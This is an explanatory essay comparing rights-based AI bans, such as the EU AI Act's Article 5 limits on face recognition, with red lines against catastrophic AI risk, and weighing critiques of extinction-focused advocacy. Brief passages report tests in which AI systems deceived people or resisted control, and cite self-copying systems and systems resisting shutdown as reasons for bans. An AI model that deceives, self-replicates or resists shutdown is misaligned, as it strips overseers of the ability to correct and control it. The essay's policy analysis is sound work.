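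Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine public authorities, so the police may face no financial penalty. Enforcement powers began in August 2025. When the Future of Privacy Forum published *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. The think tank points out that several authorities in one country sometimes enforce different parts of the same article. The lack of cases could also mean that companies are complying, and nobody has tested which explanation is right.

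### Four tests

Czech police had used face recognition at Prague's Václav Havel Airport since 2018. They switched it off in August 2025, six months after the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act began. Iuridicum Remedium, the Czech member of EDRi, had fought the system for years and credited the Act with the shutdown. The Act required a national law to authorise live recognition, and the country had not passed one. The Czech data protection authority had also found fault with the system, so the Act was not the only pressure, but the police had kept using it through years of complaints under the older rules. This is the best example of Article 5 stopping a system in use, though it may not last, since the Czech parliament could authorise some uses at any time.

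In 2019 the Greek police ordered handheld devices for a programme called "Smart Policing", which would let officers check the faces and fingerprints of people they stopped in the street. The digital rights group Homo Digitalis complained in 2020, and the Greek data protection authority eventually ruled the programme unlawful under data protection law. Article 5 of the AI Act would probably not have helped, because an officer who holds a device up to someone's face is not identifying them at a distance.

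**Hungary's Pride law.** In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament made it possible to ban Pride events and allowed police to use face recognition to identify attendees. Attending a banned event is a petty offence punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros. This offence is far less serious than the crimes for which the AI Act permits live face recognition, so using it to scan the march would have been illegal.

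But the Hungarian system compares still pictures with official databases, so the government could say that it performs recognition from recordings, not live recognition. EDRi and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union argued that it was fast enough to count as live, since the Act's definition includes short delays to prevent evasion. No court has settled the point. In June 2025 a very large crowd marched through Budapest anyway, and police later said they would not fine the participants. Political defiance protected the marchers more visibly than Article 5 did. The case also shows why campaigners wanted to ban recognition from recordings too, since being identified the next morning can harm a demonstrator as much as being identified on the spot.

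Italy has gone from some of the strictest rules in Europe to a law permitting live facial recognition. In April 2021 its data protection authority ruled that it was unlawful for police to use SARI Real Time, a system that could compare passers-by with a list of up to 10,000 faces. According to Biometric Update's *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*, the regulator feared indiscriminate mass surveillance. Parliament adopted a moratorium later that year and has extended it to the end of 2027.

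The moratorium is weaker than it sounds. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition that includes Amnesty's Italian branch, says it stops the owner of a cinema or supermarket from installing face recognition. Police may still search recordings if the data protection authority approves, and investigations under the judicial authorities do not need that approval. The coalition says the AI Act, rather than the moratorium, barred police from using live recognition after February 2025, because Italy had no law to authorise it. The coalition could not check whether police were complying because officials repeatedly cited state secrecy when it requested information.

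The government then set out to write that law. In late July 2026 a Commission spokesperson described face recognition in public spaces as clearly banned, without mentioning the exceptions. Ministers approved a revised decree on 4 August. According to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026), the revisions add safeguards, including a ban on permanent biometric archives and a check by both a prosecutor and a judge, but leave the core of the decree unchanged.

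Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* differs on who gives authorisation, naming only the public prosecutor for preventing threats and finding missing people. This matters because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve access to phone records. Each authorisation must name the area and the people sought. It lasts up to fifteen days and can be extended by fifteen more.

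If police scan a crowd without permission, they must stop and delete the data, except for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The data protection authority had asked for that exception to be defined in law, but the government left it vague. The decree must appear in the Official Gazette before it takes effect, and it still had not when Il Sole 24 Ore wrote about it in September. McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*, reported on 1 October that live recognition had begun, but this is a single trade-press report and should be treated as unconfirmed.

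The decree also affects recordings. *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a submission to the Italian parliament, asked members to delete an article on searching the faces of people who enter places or events with public-order concerns. Rome's Olimpico football stadium already had such a system, which could compare a suspect's face with every spectator's. The investigative outlet IrpiMedia reports that the interior minister assured the Senate in March 2025 that the system complied with privacy rules. The data protection authority challenged the system about two months later, and the ministry suspended it. The new decree could provide the legal basis that the system lacked.

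Data protection law and the regulators who enforce it were therefore mainly responsible for stopping these systems in Italy, as in Greece. The AI Act kept live recognition switched off for a time and probably helped to tighten the decree, but it also set out which uses the government could authorise.

### The AI Omnibus

In 2026 the EU amended the Act before much of it had started to apply. The AI Omnibus, which negotiators agreed on 7 May, added two bans to Article 5, effective from 2 December 2026. They cover "nudification" systems, which make intimate images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A coalition that had sought more bans for five years urged the Parliament to reject the whole package.

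Its main reason was the rest of the package. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the groups objected that most duties for high-risk systems would now start in December 2027 or August 2028, with a deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. Companies would also have to publish less when they decide for themselves that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk. The delay directly affects the campaigns because the Act's limits on searching recordings are among the high-risk duties, so those limits would not yet be in force if another case like Hungary's arose before the duties start.

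The coalition also disliked how the negotiators had written the nudification ban. It agreed that the abuse is serious, but thought the wording should address consent for adults rather than intimacy and identifiable body parts. A broad ban could lead companies to block consensual sexual expression, sexual health information and security research. The groups did not want developers to be liable merely because somebody could misuse a general-purpose system. They also objected to the procedure, since the Act already has an annual review in which the Commission can propose new bans, with time to consult those affected. The old gaps, such as exports and emotion recognition by police, remained. The coalition warned against using "a headline ban" to make a deregulatory package look protective.

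Supporters of the Omnibus argued that technical standards and official guidance were not ready, so companies would have had to meet duties without knowing what compliance required. The coalition replied that the EU should have sped up the guidance, an argument that would have been more useful a year earlier. The final wording also partly addresses the worry about general-purpose systems. It covers systems meant to make such images, systems where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of inadequate safeguards, and people who deliberately use a system to make them. A developer with good safeguards should not be in breach if somebody defeats them, though the coalition remained cautious.

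The objection to procedure is harder to dismiss. The Omnibus, which became law in July, showed that a majority can reopen Article 5 quickly. This time it added bans, but a majority could use the same route to widen an exception.

### Britain and the United States

British campaigners have not won a ban like those in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. In October 2023, 65 MPs and peers and 31 rights and race-equality groups called for police and private companies to stop using live facial recognition immediately. Police have since expanded their use of it, and the government's planned law would regulate the practice rather than end it.

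In the United States, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, most recently in September 2026, but no version has passed. The 2023 version would have barred federal agencies from using the technology until Congress expressly allowed it, and withheld some public-safety grants from states and cities that kept using it. Because the moratorium had no end date, it would have been close in effect to a ban, though easier to lift.

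American campaigners have done better locally, starting with San Francisco's 2019 ban on city agencies using face recognition, but some of those wins did not last. Virginia tightly restricted its use by local police in 2021, then replaced the restriction with a list of permitted uses a year later. New Orleans banned face recognition in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022 to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the city's police had not kept to even the looser rule and had for two years received live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras.

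## How do these red lines differ from those against catastrophe, and do they conflict?

The New Orleans ban limited what police could do with technology that already worked. Campaigners against catastrophe mostly want to limit the technology itself, in some cases before anyone has used it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours in this way. A ban on mass surveillance forbids anyone to use a system to track people in public, even if the system is capable of it. A ban on help with biological weapons requires developers to build systems that refuse to give it, even when a user tries to trick them.

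| | Rights-based red lines | Catastrophic-risk red lines |
|---|---|---|
| What they forbid | Uses, such as scanning the faces in a crowd | Mostly capabilities and behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission |
| Evidence | Documented cases | Tests of current systems and forecasts about later ones |
| Justification | The use violates rights | The harm could be vast or irreversible |
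| The state's role | Often the offender | Mainly the enforcer |

Some proposals don't fit this pattern. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, is meant to prevent catastrophe, but it forbids a use of AI, and states are the most likely to break it.

Rights campaigners and campaigners against catastrophe rely on different evidence because of the size of the harm. A Dutch court could examine SyRI after it had flagged real people, but a ban meant to prevent human extinction has to come before the harm occurs. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for an international agreement, therefore point to tests in which AI systems deceived people or resisted control. They also cite a forecast with a median date of 2027 for AI that can spread across the internet by itself. Rights campaigners make predictions too, such as that narrow permissions will widen,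 but they can also cite documented cases.

Rights-based red lines are usually more absolute than those against catastrophe. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reserves the term "red line" for harms "inherent to a system's purpose", which no safeguard can prevent. An AI catastrophe would more often come from malfunction or misuse, which better engineering might prevent. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A company may cross such a threshold once its safeguards are good enough, so these thresholds are not red lines in the strict sense.

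The OECD article proposes a stricter rule, under which developers would have to show in advance, with high confidence, that a system will not cross the line. It says of many makers of today's large language models that "probably they cannot" do this. If governments enforced the rule, some leading AI systems might have to come off the market, which would cost far more than a ban on scanning crowds.

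### Bans and duties in the AI Act

The AI Act treats catastrophe as a risk to manage. Article 5 forbids certain uses, with exceptions, while a separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The law classes the most capable of these models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs in this class. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, less than half the maximum for breaking Article 5.

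Signatories to a voluntary code of practice must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

An employer who uses software to read employees' moods therefore breaks the law at once, unless a medical or safety exception applies, but a developer whose model could help a novice make a pathogen does not if it has assessed the danger and reduced it enough. Rights campaigners rejected this approach of assessing and reducing risk for face recognition. Only the campaigners concerned with rights got bans, although Article 5 has gaps. The duties to assess and reduce risk also serve these campaigners, since the legal definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights.

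### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reports more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories at the launch. The totals have since passed 300 and 90.

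The signatories list "systematic human rights violations" among the dangers, alongside engineered pandemics. The organisers' examples of possible red lines include bans on social scoring and mass surveillance. UNESCO's member states had endorsed both bans in 2021. Predictive policing is not among the examples, and the organisers do not commit to any particular red line. Mass surveillance was not one of the six concerns that they report came up at every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

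Several people and groups from the human rights field did sign, including Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; the head of Reporters Without Borders; and the digital rights groups Paradigm Initiative and LAPIN. Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, signed too. So did ALLAI, whose co-founder Virginia Dignum reportedly threatened to leave the EU's expert group in 2019 if its guidelines discussed superintelligence. But EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty and ARTICLE 19 were not on the list of organisations in July 2026. They may have declined or never considered it.

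Governments had not reached the agreement by early December 2026. In July, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to the UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, António Guterres used "red lines" as his heading for human rights. He said that machines may inform decisions in policing, justice and healthcare, but humans must make them. For the most advanced systems, he asked for common baselines and common ways to evaluate risks, which is much the same division as in the AI Act.

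On 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if states meet that deadline, the framework will come almost a year later than the Global Call wanted, and it would not have to ban anything.

In early 2026, Anthropic drew a line similar to the campaigners' own when it refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, defended the company's right to refuse but wanted legislation to protect people's privacy. Other rights groups were less supportive. Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026) describes a court brief, supporting neither side, which argued that Anthropic's red line fails to address the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous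 military AI. In June, Access Now joined another brief that supported neither side.

### Objections to the focus on catastrophe

The best-known clash between the two camps came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Within days, Bender, Gebru and their colleagues replied that the harms come from people and companies using AI now, rather than from imagined "digital minds". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. *The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, takes the same position and treats predictions of doom and of utopia as two forms of the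 same hype.

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin and Zurich, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) give a more careful version of the argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but make four objections to how others calculate and promote them.

Loi and colleagues start with technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does. They argue that people who accept this belief ask how to align superintelligence with human values, and stop asking whether to build it and who should decide. This is a fair criticism of somebody who funds only alignment research, but it is weak against people who want a binding ban, because a ban makes sense only if governments can still prevent what they are banning.

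The second objection is to false precision, especially in calculations that include vast numbers of future people. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If we also count a million billion possible descendants, it saves about a billion, which outweighs the benefit of any campaign against face recognition. Loi and colleagues object that even a tiny, made-up probability can outweigh every present concern in this way.

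But many people who fear AI can make their case without appealing to future generations. If someone puts the chance that AI kills everybody within ten years at 5%, the expected toll is 400 million deaths among people now alive. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to dispute the 5%.

There are good reasons to dispute it. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The question set no deadline, so the answer does not mean 5% within ten years. When the question named loss of control as the cause, the median rose to 10%, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one. Loi and colleagues also cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object that extinction by AI has "no reference class",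 meaning no set of similar past events from which to estimate its probability.

These criticisms show that the numbers are unreliable, but not that they are too high. AI has also advanced a great deal since the survey. Governments prepare for wars and new diseases without dependable odds, and they could do the same here. Rights campaigners have little basis for insisting on exact probabilities, since they offer none for the slide from narrow to mass surveillance.

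Loi and colleagues' third objection, which they call the illusion of neutrality, is that the arithmetic has no good way to include dignity or justice and treats a violation of someone's rights as a harm that benefits elsewhere can outweigh. Putting extinction first looks impartial because nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. This objection is their strongest because it explains why a rights campaigner could accept every estimate of the danger and still reject the method. But it does not count against catastrophic-risk red lines themselves, since a person who thinks rights are absolute can oppose a system that might kill everyone on the ground that people have a right to life.

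The fourth objection concerns money and influence. Loi and colleagues cite a figure of $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, had given to AI safety research. They add that a fellowship it funded placed a staff member with Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. They also argue that a focus on distant risks suits AI companies, which can fund safety research without giving up any current business. That may be true of research, but a ban on developing certain systems would restrict the companies directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has nevertheless signed the Global Call. His signature may show that the concern is sincere, or that an appeal with no agreed list of bans is easy to sign.

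### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* in 2016, years before the pause letter, that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms, though Crawford has since signed the Global Call. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that extinction makes headlines so easily that it draws attention from present threats, especially those to disadvantaged groups. They see a conflict of interest when technology executives lead the debate, but would still consider extinction alongside other concerns. Some critics add that fear of AI creates hype and attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then increased the fear.

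Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about existential risk make the public care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about existential risks, five about immediate risks, five about benefits, or none. They then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

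Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they still thought more likely. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment instead found a rise of 0.11 points, which could be chance, and the published figures are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points.

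Reading a few headlines is much less exposure than months of news coverage. A bigger limitation is that participants could rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Extinction also seems to be a poor theme for mobilising the public. It did worst of all the themes that *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested on 1,063 people, while jobs and children did best.

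The history of the AI Act gives some evidence on whether warnings about extinction distract lawmakers from other harms. In late May 2023, AI scientists and company heads published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, and it received enormous publicity. Any distraction did not stop the European Parliament from voting two weeks later for the widest bans of the whole legislative process, which went further than the Commission or the national governments wanted.

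The claim fits the final talks in December 2023 better. In November, France, Germany and Italy had objected to binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. Negotiators dealt with those rules first, in a session that ran through the night, and then turned to police use of face recognition. The dispute over models used up time and goodwill, so Parliament's negotiators may have conceded more on policing. But the governments had wanted exceptions for their police since 2022. The dispute over foundation models was largely about protecting European AI companies, so even if it crowded out the bans, fear of extinction was not the main cause.

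The evidence on money is thinner. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reports that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in the months after the open letters of spring 2023. Häggström, who mostly sympathizes with the safety side, warns that the increase could have other causes, and the release of ChatGPT is an obvious one. The $336 million for safety research would be a distraction only if some of it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. A foundation that cares mainly about extinction might well have spent it on pandemics instead.

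### Common ground

Present harms could make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes this case, and Loi and colleagues describe one way it could happen. Human rights violations erode democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with threats to its existence. They admit that the argument needs more research. If it is right, a ban on mass surveillance would serve both groups of campaigners. But several steps in the argument are uncertain, and someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years would probably choose a more direct measure.

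Rights groups have also begun to include catastrophic risks in their own red lines. After the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, five civil-society coalitions asked its chairs to name cases where a ban or moratorium is appropriate. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) gives their examples, which include biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, and AI that meaningfully enhances chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Access Now and ARTICLE 19 belong to one of the five coalitions, according to Global Partners Digital's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026). The coalitions based the whole list on international human rights law, so supporting it did not require accepting a calculation about future generations. They did not include systems that copy themselves or resist being switched off.

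The agreement is recent and incomplete. In May, two members of the same coalition, CCG and GNI (2026), had asked the UN to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" in its approach to AI safety. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes in the chairs' summary of the Dialogue, which came out later. These themes are human rights, children, cooperation and the gap between rich and poor countries, and they do not include bans.

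Enforcement could cause a more lasting conflict. The Global Call's organisers suggest that governments license advanced AI systems and that an international body, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, check compliance. This would give states new inspection powers, when rights campaigners have spent years trying to take surveillance powers away from them. Inspecting a data centre need not threaten anyone's privacy, but a company may have to monitor all its users' private conversations to catch one who wants help with a biological weapon. Campaigners who object to scanning a whole crowd for ten suspects could object to this monitoring for the same reason.
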